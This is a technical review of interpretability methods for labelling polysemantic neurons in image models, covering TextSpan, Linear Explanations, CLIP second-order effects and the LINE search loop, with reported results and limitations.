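Forbidding the word "boat" doesn't change the neuron or the images, so synonyms keep their scores. The search may then propose "ship", "vessel" and "yacht", and if it has few rounds, it could end before it reaches "lamp". LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues' search loop, forbids repeated proposals in this way. A program could also forbid every word similar to "boat", but it might then miss a separate trigger with a related name, such as "lighthouse".

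Dropping the images also helps methods that examine only top-activating images. In the earlier example of 5,000 boats and 5,000 lamps among 100,000 images, the top 100 usually contained no lamps when the activations had the smaller spread. Without the boats, nearly all of the top 100 would be lamps, and an ordinary one-label method could name them. A brief literature search found no published method for image models that labels a neuron, drops the images the label covers and labels the rest. Hoang and colleagues come close by separating a neuron's 36 most similar images from the other 14, but they never label the 14.

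Subtracting the predicted activation keeps all the images and lowers the boats' activations from 4 to 0. An image that shows both a boat and a lamp can still count as evidence for "lamp".

The clearest example of removing a direction is TextSpan, an algorithm for attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention layers. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) presents the algorithm, which chooses from 3,498 sentences. In each round, it selects the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's outputs. It then removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining sentences, so a near-synonym would explain little of the variation that is left.

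For one head, the first three descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, which suggests that the head specialises in shapes. With 60 descriptions for each head in the last four layers, the simplified model classified 72.77 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25 percent for the full model. TextSpan can't work directly on a neuron's activation, because the activation is a single number with no directions to remove.

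### What can go wrong

When the program drops images that contain boats, it also loses lamp images that contain boats. If 20 of the 50 lamp images contain boats, only 30 remain for the next round, and if all 50 do, none remain. Subtracting the boat response instead preserves the lamp response if the neuron adds the two. For example, if the boat response is 4 and the lamp response is 3, the activation is 7, and subtracting 4 leaves 3. If the activation is only the larger of the two responses, it is 4, and subtracting 4 leaves 0. Averaging over the activation map tends to add responses from different parts of an image, while taking the maximum keeps only the larger one.

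The program also needs a detector, such as CLIP, to decide which images show boats. In the example of 5,000 boats and 5,000 lamps, a detector that misses 5 percent of the boats leaves 250 behind. Because boats activate the neuron more strongly, about 73 of the new top 100 images would still be boats. Even a detector that missed only 1 percent would leave about 22 boats in the top 100. Missed boats have less effect on scores averaged over all of a word's images. If subtraction misses 5 percent of the boats, the average activation across all boats still falls to 0.2, well below the lamps' average of 3.

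The program can mistake one concept for another that often occurs with it. Suppose that 40 of the 50 lamps are in bedrooms, that another ten bedroom images contain no lamp, and that the detector recognises only half of the lamps. After the program subtracts the boats' activation, "bedroom" can account for 64 percent of the remaining squared activation and "lamp" for only 50 percent. The program would choose "bedroom", although bedrooms without lamps don't activate the neuron.

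*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this problem with images that resemble the top-activating ones but activate the neuron only weakly. For the lamp neuron, these could be bedrooms without lamps. The method uses such images both when a vision-language model proposes labels and when CLIP selects one. It aims to give more specific labels, but it could also help a repeated search avoid subtracting the wrong concept.

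Removing a direction can also weaken a related trigger. If a neuron's vector were 4 × boat + 3 × lighthouse, and the two directions had a similarity of 0.6, removing the boat direction would lower the lighthouse's contribution from 3 to 1.9. An unrelated text that scored 2 could then rank above it.

The last difficulty is deciding when to stop searching. In the invented dataset, nothing remains after boats and lamps, but a real neuron always has some unexplained activation. With thousands of words to choose from, at least one will probably match part of it by chance. A program can stop after a fixed number of concepts or when the next concept adds too little, but someone has to choose the limit in both cases.

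### Why weaker activations matter

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, apply a form of successive subtraction to ordinary neurons. They begin by testing how much of a neuron's effect on a network comes from its top-activating images. They set each ResNet-50 channel to zero in turn and measured the effect on 50,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they combined the changes in accuracy and in loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are:

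I = (ΔAccuracy − ΔLoss) / 2

Each change is the result with the neuron minus the result without it, as a share of the network's total accuracy or loss. The absolute values of I were then summed over the top-activating images and divided by the same sum over all images.

| Top-activating images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
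| 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN's 15 images account for about 0.25 percent of the average neuron's effect, and CLIP-Dissect's 100 images for 1.5 percent. Strong activations have more effect per image than weak ones, especially in the last block, but they are far rarer.

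This is good evidence that a label based on 100 images misses most of a neuron's effect on the output, but weaker evidence that other triggers account for the rest. Setting a channel to zero removes its usual low activation as well as its response to particular objects, so it can slightly change the prediction even for an image that contains no trigger. The absolute values also count images on which the neuron makes the network less accurate. Replacing the activation with its average would separate unusual responses from the neuron's normal level.

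### Adding concepts to a weighted sum

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁|x) + w₂ · P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, and w is the concept's weight. For the invented neuron, the sum would be 4 × boat + 3 × lamp. Because the weights can differ, the simulation correlation would be 1 even if lamps activated the neuron only weakly. In that case, the unweighted "boat or lamp" scored below "boat" alone.

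One version of the method takes the probabilities from an image's class labels and the broader categories above them. Another estimates them with SigLIP for 8,438 concepts. The program then finds the weights in two steps. It first fits a sum over all the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter sum, starting with no concepts. In each round, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights from the first step, adds the one that best predicts the neuron together with those already chosen, and recalculates the weights of all the chosen concepts.

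The program refits the sum, which has much the same effect as subtracting the boats' activation. Once the sum includes "boat", adding "ship" would barely improve the prediction, while adding "lamp" would explain activations that "boat" can't. This gives "lamp" an advantage over synonyms of "boat" that it lacks when a program only forbids words.

The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate raises the correlation on held-out images by at least 0.02. For the invented neuron, "lamp" passes because it raises the correlation from 0.79 to 1. The concept would fail if the 50 lamps had an activation below about 0.8, or if the dataset contained only three lamps at an activation of 3. The rule is stricter for later concepts. A first concept needs a correlation of only 0.02, but if it reaches 0.30, an unrelated second concept needs a correlation of about 0.11 on its own to raise the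 total to 0.32. The search will therefore miss some real but rare triggers.

### How much the extra concepts add

Oikarinen and Weng compared predicted and actual activations on 10,000 new images. For ResNet-50, the SigLIP version had a correlation of 0.377, about twice CLIP-Dissect's 0.187. This difference doesn't isolate the benefit of using several concepts, because the two methods also choose concepts differently. In a 2025 comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested versions of Linear Explanations limited to one concept.

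| Version | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, several | Vision transformer, one concept | Vision transformer, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.324 |
| SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.297 | 0.349 |

With class labels, the extra concepts raised the correlation by 63 percent on ResNet-50 and 20 percent on the vision transformer. Gains were similar in the SigLIP version, although the two studies may have used different SigLIP models to choose the concepts. The explanations averaged more than four concepts on ResNet-50 and about two on the transformer. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the transformer's neurons tend to be either fairly monosemantic or very hard to interpret, and both kinds get short explanations.

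Adding concepts one at a time doesn't seem to cause the improvement. When Oikarinen and Weng skipped the second step and kept the five concepts with the highest weights from the first, the correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.314 with class labels and 0.377 with SigLIP, as good as or better than the full method. The gradual search mainly helps by allowing a different number of concepts for each neuron.

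A correlation can rise even if the search finds no unrelated trigger. The explanation of ResNet-50's neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, which could all belong to one trigger, snow sports. But the neuron also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which the single-label methods missed. Sled dogs could connect dogs with snow, so it would be useful to test whether dogs photographed indoors also activate the neuron.

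Another neuron has less obviously related triggers. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "lobster", while Network Dissection and MILAN both labelled it as hands. Linear Explanations with class labels gave 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument. The hands may belong to people holding the instruments or the lobsters. The SigLIP version returned three concepts, "seafood", "crustacean" and "wind instrument", for what are probably two triggers.

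Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The SigLIP version scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022, so the longer explanations capture more of the neurons' effect on the loss, but still very little of it. No large human study has tested the extra concepts. The study by Oikarinen and colleagues included only the one-concept version, which scored highest of the five methods. That result supports the choice of the main concept but not of the others.

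### Turning a CLIP neuron into a direction

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, obtain a vector for each neuron by following its effect to CLIP's output. When a neuron is active on an image token, it adds a fixed vector w to that token, multiplied by its activation. Attention heads in later layers then carry part of this vector to the output. The researchers call the total contribution through these heads the neuron's second-order effect:

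φ(I) = Σ (pᵢ · aᵢ) · (P W w)

The sum runs over all later heads and all tokens. For image I, pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, and aᵢ is the attention a head gives that token. W is the head's fixed transformation, and P converts the result into the space that images share with text. The image affects only the first bracket, so the amount each head contributes varies between images, but the direction stays the same.

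The researchers study second-order effects because a neuron's direct contribution to the output is nearly constant across images. Its overall effect is also hard to measure by switching it off, because other neurons can compensate. Removing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 percent, compared with 52.3 percent when the researchers removed the overall effects and let later layers adjust.

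The effect could still point in different directions for different images, since the balance between heads varies. To find the main direction, the researchers selected the images with the largest effects and calculated the first principal component of those effects, the direction along which they vary most. In layer 9, this component accounts for 48 percent of the variation. When the researchers replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with movement along that neuron's main direction, accuracy hardly fell, so the discarded variation seems to matter little for classification.

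Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. This appears to conflict with the ResNet-50 results, where the top 2 percent of images account for only 10 percent of the average neuron's effect, but the studies used different networks and measures. Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether accuracy changed when they replaced many small effects with an average, while Oikarinen and Weng set activations to zero and added up even tiny changes. Both results suggest examining more images than most labelling methods do, because 2 percent of 50,000 images is 1,000 images.

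### From a direction to a list of texts

Gandelsman and colleagues then approximate the neuron's direction r as a weighted sum of text directions:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

To find the texts, they use orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm for building such sums. It selects the text most similar to r, subtracts that text's contribution, and selects the text most similar to what remains. After each selection, it recalculates the weights of all the chosen texts and subtracts their weighted sum from r. If r were 4 × boat + 3 × lamp, it would select "boat" and then "lamp", and nothing would remain.

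The texts came from either a list of common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats. The list includes land vehicles as well as a boat, whereas a method that forbade only the word "yacht" might have continued with other boats.

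It is less clear whether cars and boats are unrelated triggers of this neuron. Its top descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand, so "luxury" might cover much of the list, though not another top description, a Bullmastiff's neck folds. Testing the neuron on rowing boats and cheap cars would help show whether it responds to luxury or to cars and boats in general.

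The researchers choose the length of the list in advance, so it doesn't indicate how many triggers a neuron has. They tried lengths from 4 to 128 and needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original classification accuracy. This CLIP model's shared space has only 512 dimensions, so 128 texts chosen from thousands could probably reproduce much of almost any direction. Short lists are easier to interpret but omit some concepts. For the illustrated neurons, the 50 images with the largest effects include concepts missing from the top four texts.

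Negative weights are also hard to interpret. With common words, neuron 974 has positive weights for "runners" and "races" and a negative weight for "dolphin". With image descriptions, the signs are reversed, with a negative weight for a photograph of a race and a positive one for a hammerhead shark. This may be because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether races or sea animals activate the neuron.

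More fundamentally, r describes what the neuron adds to CLIP's output. The neuron writes the same vector w whether a boat or a lamp activates it, so the texts will describe what activates the neuron only if w represents those things. The cars and boats in neuron 2914's images suggest that it can, but generating images from each text and recording the neuron's activation would test this directly.

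### Testing the texts with generated images

Gandelsman and colleagues instead test whether the texts can be used to mislead CLIP. If the same neurons push CLIP's output towards both "dog" and "elephant", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP classify the picture as a dog.

To find such combinations, they subtract the text vector of the correct class from that of the wrong class, which gives a direction v. They select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most closely with v, and score each word j:

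score(j) = Σ γⱼ · ⟨v, r⟩

The sum runs over the selected neurons, γⱼ is the word's weight in a neuron's list, and ⟨v, r⟩ measures how strongly the neuron favours the wrong class. The language model LLaMA 3 uses the 25 highest-scoring words to write picture descriptions that name the correct class but not the wrong one. A text-to-image model then generates 100 pictures, and the researchers remove any that show the wrong class or omit the correct one.

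The table gives the number of successful pictures per 100, averaged over three runs. The comparison methods take words from the neurons' overall effects, choose words only for their similarity to v, or use 100 random neurons.

| Correct class → CLIP's answer | Second-order effects | Overall effects | Similar words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
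| dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The words from second-order effects had the highest average in every task, but most of the pictures still failed to mislead CLIP, and the results for birds and frogs varied considerably between runs. The comparison with similar words is the most informative, because it suggests that the neurons' lists contain associations that can't be found from text similarity alone.

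Adding secondary concepts to pictures changes some of CLIP's answers, which is causal evidence that these concepts can influence its decisions. But the experiment combines words from 100 neurons and puts several of those words into each picture, so a changed answer can't confirm a second trigger for any one neuron. For neuron 2914, a stronger test would add a yacht to a picture, check that the neuron becomes active, and then suppress it to see whether CLIP's answer changes back.

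### Keeping synthetic images different

An early relative of these methods looks for several triggers at once, without removing any. It is the penalty on similar images that revealed the cars for unit 55 of mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* calls a "diversity term". For each image, the program first calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ Aᵢ(x, y) · Aⱼ(x, y)

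The resulting table of numbers, G, describes an image's textures and patterns without recording where they appear. The diversity term compares these tables for every pair of images a and b:

C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The program adjusts the images to raise both the neuron's activation and C. If one image already shows a cat, another cat with similar fur would lower C, so a car that also activates the neuron is a better choice.

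The term can also correct a label that is too narrow. For unit 143 of mixed4a, ordinary optimisation produced an image that looked like the tops of dogs' heads, including eyes. Several of the more varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

The method's main weakness is that it rewards differences between images even when a neuron has only one trigger. The paper reports that the method can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, or make images differ in unnatural ways. For the neuron that responds to balls, it didn't clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. The varied images therefore suggest possible triggers, which a researcher still has to check against photographs.

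## Search loops driven by a language model and an image generator

A labelling program can also find concepts that activate a neuron by guessing and testing. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the neuron's response to them is scored to guide the next proposal. The program can test any concept the language model can describe, even if no photograph in the probing dataset shows it. LINE, the clearest test of this approach, often finishes with two unrelated concepts that both activate the neuron strongly. Most of these pairs probably come from the list of classes LINE starts with, while the loop itself tends to produce variations on the strongest concept.

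### One run of LINE

LINE needs only a neuron's activations, not the network's weights. It first runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and averages the neuron's activation for each class. The five classes with the highest averages go onto a scoreboard, along with five random classes included to encourage exploration. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then produces pictures of all ten classes, and LINE rescores the classes on these pictures so that their scores are comparable with later ones.

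Ten rounds follow. In each, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, receives the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of up to three words. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, with varied camera angles and lighting, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation:

s(t) = (1 / 5) · Σ a(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture of concept t. After the tenth round, Llama receives the three highest-scoring concepts and writes a label summarising what they share. LINE scores this summary in the same way and uses the highest-scoring concept as the final label, so it chooses the summary only if the summary's pictures activate the neuron most.

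Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the average activation over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't rank good candidates. The average does rank them, but it also always rewards finding a slightly stronger version of the best concept. Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs behind a neuron's lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest ones, and the average doesn't reward finding those lower-activation inputs.

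### The forbidden list and the scoreboard

To keep Llama from repeating itself, each prompt lists its earlier proposals as forbidden concepts. The list omits the ten classes that LINE put on the scoreboard at the start. A separate rule in the prompt bans any "previously used concept", but the published pseudocode has no step that rejects a repeat, so Llama can propose a starting class again. The image generator uses the same random seed whenever it draws the same concept, so a repeat wastes a round by producing the same pictures and score.

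In *Source code for src.model.concept_history*, a page of the project's published code, a new concept replaces the lowest-scoring entry on the scoreboard if it scores higher. Otherwise, the program removes an entry at random, with a probability that increases with the entry's distance from the top score, and adds the new concept. The program never removes the top concept. If Llama proposes a concept that is already on the scoreboard, the program still removes an entry but adds nothing new, so the scoreboard can shrink.

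Under these rules, a strong second trigger will usually still be on the scoreboard at the end, although Llama may never have explored it. Suppose the scoreboard holds "boat" at 4, "lamp" at 3 and eight concepts at 0, and Llama proposes another concept that scores 0. The program would remove "lamp" with a probability of only 1 in 33.

### Ten rounds on neuron 1255

Zaigrajew and colleagues publish a full record of the search for neuron 1255 in the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. The other six classes, which included a dog breed, a beer glass and chocolate sauce, scored between 0.06 and 0.27.

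| Round | Llama's proposal | Score | Already on the starting scoreboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 | yes |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 | no |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 | no |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 | no |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 | no |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 | no |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 | no |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 | yes |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 | yes |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 | no |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 | no |

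The third round succeeded in finding "weightlifting", which isn't an ImageNet class and scored about two-thirds higher than the best starting class. The next seven rounds all stayed with weights and bars, and none produced a concept that scored as high as "pool table" had at the start. Three of the ten rounds repeated a starting class. The final scoreboard has seven entries, the number the published code would leave after three repeats, and none of the six low-scoring starting classes remain.

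Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude from this record that the search sometimes stalls on duplicates and that it "fixates on the highest-scoring path", neglecting secondary features that could reflect the neuron's polysemanticity. The most obvious neglected feature is the pool table. Llama never proposed "billiard hall", "snooker" or "card table", any of which would have helped show why pool tables activate the neuron. Instead, it proposed features that pool tables and dumbbells might share, first "flat surface" and finally "table-based exercise".

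The record doesn't establish that neuron 1255 is polysemantic. The network learned to recognise scenes, so the neuron might respond to recreation rooms, where both weights and pool tables are common. Pictures of a pool table outdoors and of a recreation room without any equipment would help to decide between these explanations. The search ended without trying either, so it left open whether the neuron has a second trigger.

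Some of the low scores may also reflect ambiguous wording, since Stable Diffusion XL could have drawn "bar" as a place that serves drinks and "iron" as a clothes iron. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that for very abstract concepts, such as "weighted axis", the instructions about lighting and camera angle often overshadowed the concept.

### Why the search stays on one path

The prompt accounts for much of this behaviour. It requires each new concept to relate to the highest-scored ones and to "generalize, unify, or creatively combine" relevant concepts. If "boat" scores 4 and "lamp" scores 3, "ship" fits the first rule well. "Lampshade" would also be allowed, since "lamp" is near the top, but no rule requires Llama to explore "boat" and "lamp" separately.

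The prompt also contains four worked examples, and in each one a single idea covers all the high scorers. For instance, a football, a ladybird, dice and a Dalmatian lead to "polka dots", and a door, a screen and a book lead to "rectangle". These examples suit neurons that respond to one pattern or shape, but they are misleading for polysemantic neurons because they bias Llama towards a single answer even when a mixed list has two unrelated causes.

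The forbidden list does little to counter this because it excludes only specific words, so Llama can still propose near-synonyms. In the record for neuron 1255, it moved from "bar" to "heavy bar" to "weight bar". Each such proposal that scores moderately well then takes a place on the scoreboard, often displacing one of the random classes. In later rounds, Llama receives a list with more concepts related to the dominant one and fewer alternatives, which makes it more likely to propose another related concept.

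LINE outputs the concept with the highest average, so it would return one label even if its search explored widely. Zaigrajew and colleagues list among LINE's main limitations that the search may explore only one direction for a polysemantic neuron, and they suggest more diverse exploration. They also warn that a single label can give auditors false confidence, and they recommend reporting the full scoreboard.

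### Scoreboards with two unrelated concepts

The scoreboards are more informative than the labels. For neuron 153 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "street sign" scored 2.98 and "table lamp" 2.93. Only 1 percent of ImageNet images activate this neuron above 1.82, so pictures generated for either concept activate it strongly on average. The summary label, apparently "man-made object", scored 0.27. It would cover both signs and lamps, but most man-made objects hardly activate the neuron.

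LINE labels this neuron "street sign", with an AUC of 0.99. The gap between "street sign" and "table lamp" is only 0.05, based on five pictures of each, so different pictures could easily have made "table lamp" the label. The label and its AUC alone don't show that the neuron also responds to lamps.

Neuron 153 isn't unusual. Zaigrajew and colleagues illustrate 12 randomly selected neurons from the last layers of the same network, and in six of them the two highest-scoring concepts have no obvious connection. The table shows neuron 153 and four of the six, with their labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

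| Highest-scoring concept | Second concept | Summary label | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| street sign (2.98) | table lamp (2.93) | man-made object (0.27) | lamps | aircraft |
| acorn squash (1.72) | standard schnauzer (1.62) | living thing (0.18) | squash | schnauzer |
| Bouvier des Flandres, a dog (2.25) | organ (2.16) | dog breed (0.17) | auditorium | schnauzer |
| Weimaraner, a dog (3.18) | dial telephone (2.71) | canine (0.87) | dogs | retriever |
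| peacock (3.32) | bottle cap (3.03) | iridescence (0.88) | buttons | toy dog |

The other two methods use real photographs, so they provide a partial check on the generated images. The most convincing case is the neuron for squashes and schnauzers. CLIP-Dissect found the squash and INVERT found the schnauzer, each with an AUC of about 0.97, and LINE's scoreboard includes both. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT give only one label per neuron, so they disagreed about this one, but both were probably right. The same goes for the neuron that responds to Bouviers and organs, since an organ might well be found in an auditorium.

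The evidence is weaker for the other pairs. Peacock feathers have round, shiny spots, and bottle caps and buttons are round and often shiny too, so one visual pattern could explain all three. "Iridescence" scored only 0.88, but this tests only one possible explanation, and a poor picture of an abstract quality would also score low. A sixth pair in the illustration, "French horn" and "safety pin", may have a similar explanation, since both contain loops of metal tube or wire. Two unrelated names at the top of a scoreboard are a reason to investigate, and the decisive tests would use pictures that separate the concepts from any features they might share.

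The summary step handled these neurons badly. A phrase that covered two unrelated triggers, such as "living thing", was too broad to activate the neuron. A phrase that named the category of a single trigger could do just as poorly. "Dog breed" scored 0.17 for the neuron that responds strongly to Bouviers, perhaps because the generator drew other breeds. For a neuron whose top concepts were "geyser" at 3.77 and "oxygen mask" at 2.90, the summary covered only the second, with a phrase about respirators that scored 2.24.

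Llama may also have merged two triggers into one label at least once. LINE labelled a neuron in the vision transformer DINOv3 "longhorned vehicle", with an average activation of 0.85, and its second concept was "canoe", at 0.80. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "elk" and INVERT labelled it "antelope". Most likely, the neuron responds to both horned animals and some kind of vehicle, and Llama followed its instruction to combine high-scoring concepts. If the responses to the two triggers add up, a picture containing both can score higher than a picture of either one, so the search may rank a label for an object that doesn't exist above two accurate labels.

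### Where the second concept comes from

The illustrations don't show which concepts came from the starting classes and which from Llama, but the names are good clues. In all six of the unrelated pairs from the 12 neurons, both concepts are names of ImageNet classes, as are "street sign" and "table lamp". The concepts that aren't class names are "chameleon", "bird", "turtle" and "type of turtle". Each is closely related to the other concept in its pair. For example, "bird" came second to "ptarmigan", and "type of turtle" came second to "turtle".

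Llama could have proposed some of the class names itself, as it did with "dumbbell". But nothing would have led it to propose a dial telephone for a neuron whose best concept was a Weimaraner, and the prompt's rules discouraged doing so. This suggests that the initial sweep of 1,000 classes found nearly all the unrelated second concepts, and that the loop mostly added concepts related to the first.

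The loop can even hide an unrelated concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues show neuron 589 of the scene-trained ResNet-50 twice, apparently once for the network's last convolutional block and once for the pooling layer that averages it. Both should give the same activations, and the 1 percent threshold is 1.26 in each. "Rapeseed" ranked first both times. Second place went to "bee eater", a brightly coloured bird and an ImageNet class, at 1.16 in one run, and to what seems to be "parachute seed", at 1.17, in the other. Llama probably proposed the seed because of the word "rapeseed", and its proposal pushed the bird out of the top two by 0.01.

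The sweep adds a second trigger to the scoreboard only if one of its classes is among the neuron's top five or the five chosen at random. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so if a neuron responds to dogs and slightly less to telephones, its top five could easily all be dog breeds. Llama has to propose any trigger that isn't an ImageNet class. In a comparison with other ways of synthesising images, LINE never found concepts that strongly activated a neuron associated with graduation gowns. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to starting classes unrelated to the feature and to the difficulty of describing it.

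### How much the loop contributes

On average, Llama generated the winning label for 25 percent of neurons, and the other 75 percent kept an ImageNet class. The full search still improved the scores that LINE targets. Compared with using only the best class from the starting scoreboard, it raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the mean activation difference from 3.01 to 3.71.

The search hardly changed how well the labels predicted the neurons' activations over whole datasets. The simulation correlation was 0.045 with the best starting class and 0.047 after the search. On three of the six combinations of network and training data, the starting class had the higher correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that the score they maximise matches AUC and the mean activation difference, which are only weakly related to correlation. This result would be expected if the search found stronger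 examples of one trigger and left the rest of the neuron's behaviour undescribed, but correlations this low could have several other causes.

The same result weakens the paper's claim that the correlation test shows LINE's concepts match the full range of a neuron's activations, not only the highest ones. LINE's lead over the other three methods in average correlation comes almost entirely from the class sweep, and 0.047 is very low for concepts that are supposed to describe the full range.

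When LINE started with only a random tenth of the ImageNet classes, AUC fell by at most 0.06, and Llama generated up to 58 percent of the winning labels. The loop can therefore make up for a poor start when the aim is one good label. The smaller set would probably hurt the search for second triggers much more, although nobody measured this. AUC would barely change if the loop missed a second trigger. If each of a neuron's two triggers corresponds to a single class, a random tenth of the classes includes both only about 1 percent of the time.

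### Joining the top three concepts

LINE's scoreboard can supply several labels without further search. In a variant of the method, Zaigrajew and colleagues joined each neuron's three highest-scoring concepts with "AND" and evaluated the result as one description. They also evaluated each of INVERT's formulas of up to three class names as one description, replacing the symbols with words.

| Method | AUC | Mean activation difference | Simulation correlation |
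|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, three concepts | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| LINE, one concept | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, three concepts | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |

Adding two concepts raised LINE's correlation by about half, whereas ten rounds of search had raised it by about 4 percent. INVERT's correlation roughly doubled, and its three-concept formulas predicted the neurons slightly better than LINE's single labels. Reporting several concepts seems to have been more useful for predicting what a neuron does than looking for a better single concept. Linear Explanations also made gains by adding concepts to a weighted sum.

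AUC isn't very informative here, because it was already close to its maximum and it handles joined descriptions poorly. An image generator asked for a street sign and a table lamp may draw both in the same picture, or just the sign. A neuron that responds to street signs would respond strongly in either case, so the score can't show whether lamps activate it on their own. On DINOv3, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92 while the correlation rose from 0.032 to 0.047. The second and third concepts may activate DINOv3's neurons too weakly for the joined pictures to score well. For one DINOv3 neuron, "cocker spaniel" scored 0.77 and "hummingbird" 0.50, and both were below the neuron's top 1 percent.

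Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against making this variant their main method because the descriptions can be overly complicated or consist of synonyms. Synonyms do appear in the scoreboards. One neuron in ResNet-18 has "bathroom fixture" at 6.27, "hygiene fixture" at 6.26 and the summary "sanitation" at 4.84, all of which describe the same trigger. Another has "stopwatch" in first place and a phrase about measuring time in second.

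Synonyms might account for part of the higher correlation. SigLIP's similarity to an image depends on how a label is worded, so using three phrases for the same thing could average out some of the effects of wording. Comparing LINE's top three concepts with three paraphrases of its top concept would show how much of the gain comes from this, as would recalculating the correlation without the images that fit the first label. Until someone runs one of these tests, the rise from 0.047 to 0.072 is encouraging but doesn't show how many triggers LINE recovered.

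The word "AND" is also wrong for a polysemantic neuron, since either trigger is enough to activate it. The wording may have little effect on SigLIP, but a person who reads "street sign AND table lamp" could reasonably conclude that the neuron activates only when both are present.

### More rounds and other image generators

Running the loop for longer mainly improves the first label. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the search to 20 rounds for 100 neurons in each of two scene-trained networks. The best score rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, then steadily until about round 15, and then levelled off. The summary step still supplied about 4 percent of the final labels. These results measure only the strongest concept, so a neuron whose second trigger appeared in round 17 would look the same as one for which Llama proposed only synonyms in the last five rounds, unless the new trigger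 scored higher than the old one.

Extra rounds are also slow. LINE takes between six and nine minutes per neuron, and generating the images takes up 88 percent of that time on the two networks for which a breakdown was reported. Labelling all 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 would take more than nine days of computing.

The image generator affects both the search and its evaluation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion XL with FLUX.1, a newer generator, LINE's highest scores did not change significantly. But the AUC of its labels fell from 0.95 to 0.93, because the benchmark also uses pictures made with Stable Diffusion XL, which favours labels found with that generator. The two versions scored nearly the same, 0.046 and 0.047, on the correlation test, which uses no generated pictures.

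When the search is for a second trigger, the greater danger is a badly drawn concept, as in SIEVE's check, because it will score low and Llama will stop pursuing it. A concept can also score too high, because a generated picture contains more than the concept in the prompt. In the scene-trained ResNet-50, one neuron was labelled "miniskirt", which scored 1.28 against 1.22 for "washbasin". That label had an AUC of 0.88, while CLIP-Dissect's label for the same neuron, "bathroom", had an AUC of 0.97. "Washbasin" was probably the better concept to pursue, and the miniskirt pictures may have scored well because of something else in them.

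### Changes that would favour secondary triggers

Zaigrajew and colleagues haven't tested any of the following changes. They are inferences from how the loop works and from the neurons described above.

The easiest change would be to choose more varied starting classes. LINE already measures all 1,000 classes, so it could take the highest-scoring one, then the highest-scoring one that isn't similar to it, and so on. For a neuron that responds to dogs and telephones, the search would then start with one dog class and one telephone class instead of five dog classes. This would probably help more than any change to the prompt, since the sweep seems to find most of the unrelated second concepts. The forbidden list should also include the starting classes, which would have saved three of the ten rounds on neuron 1255.

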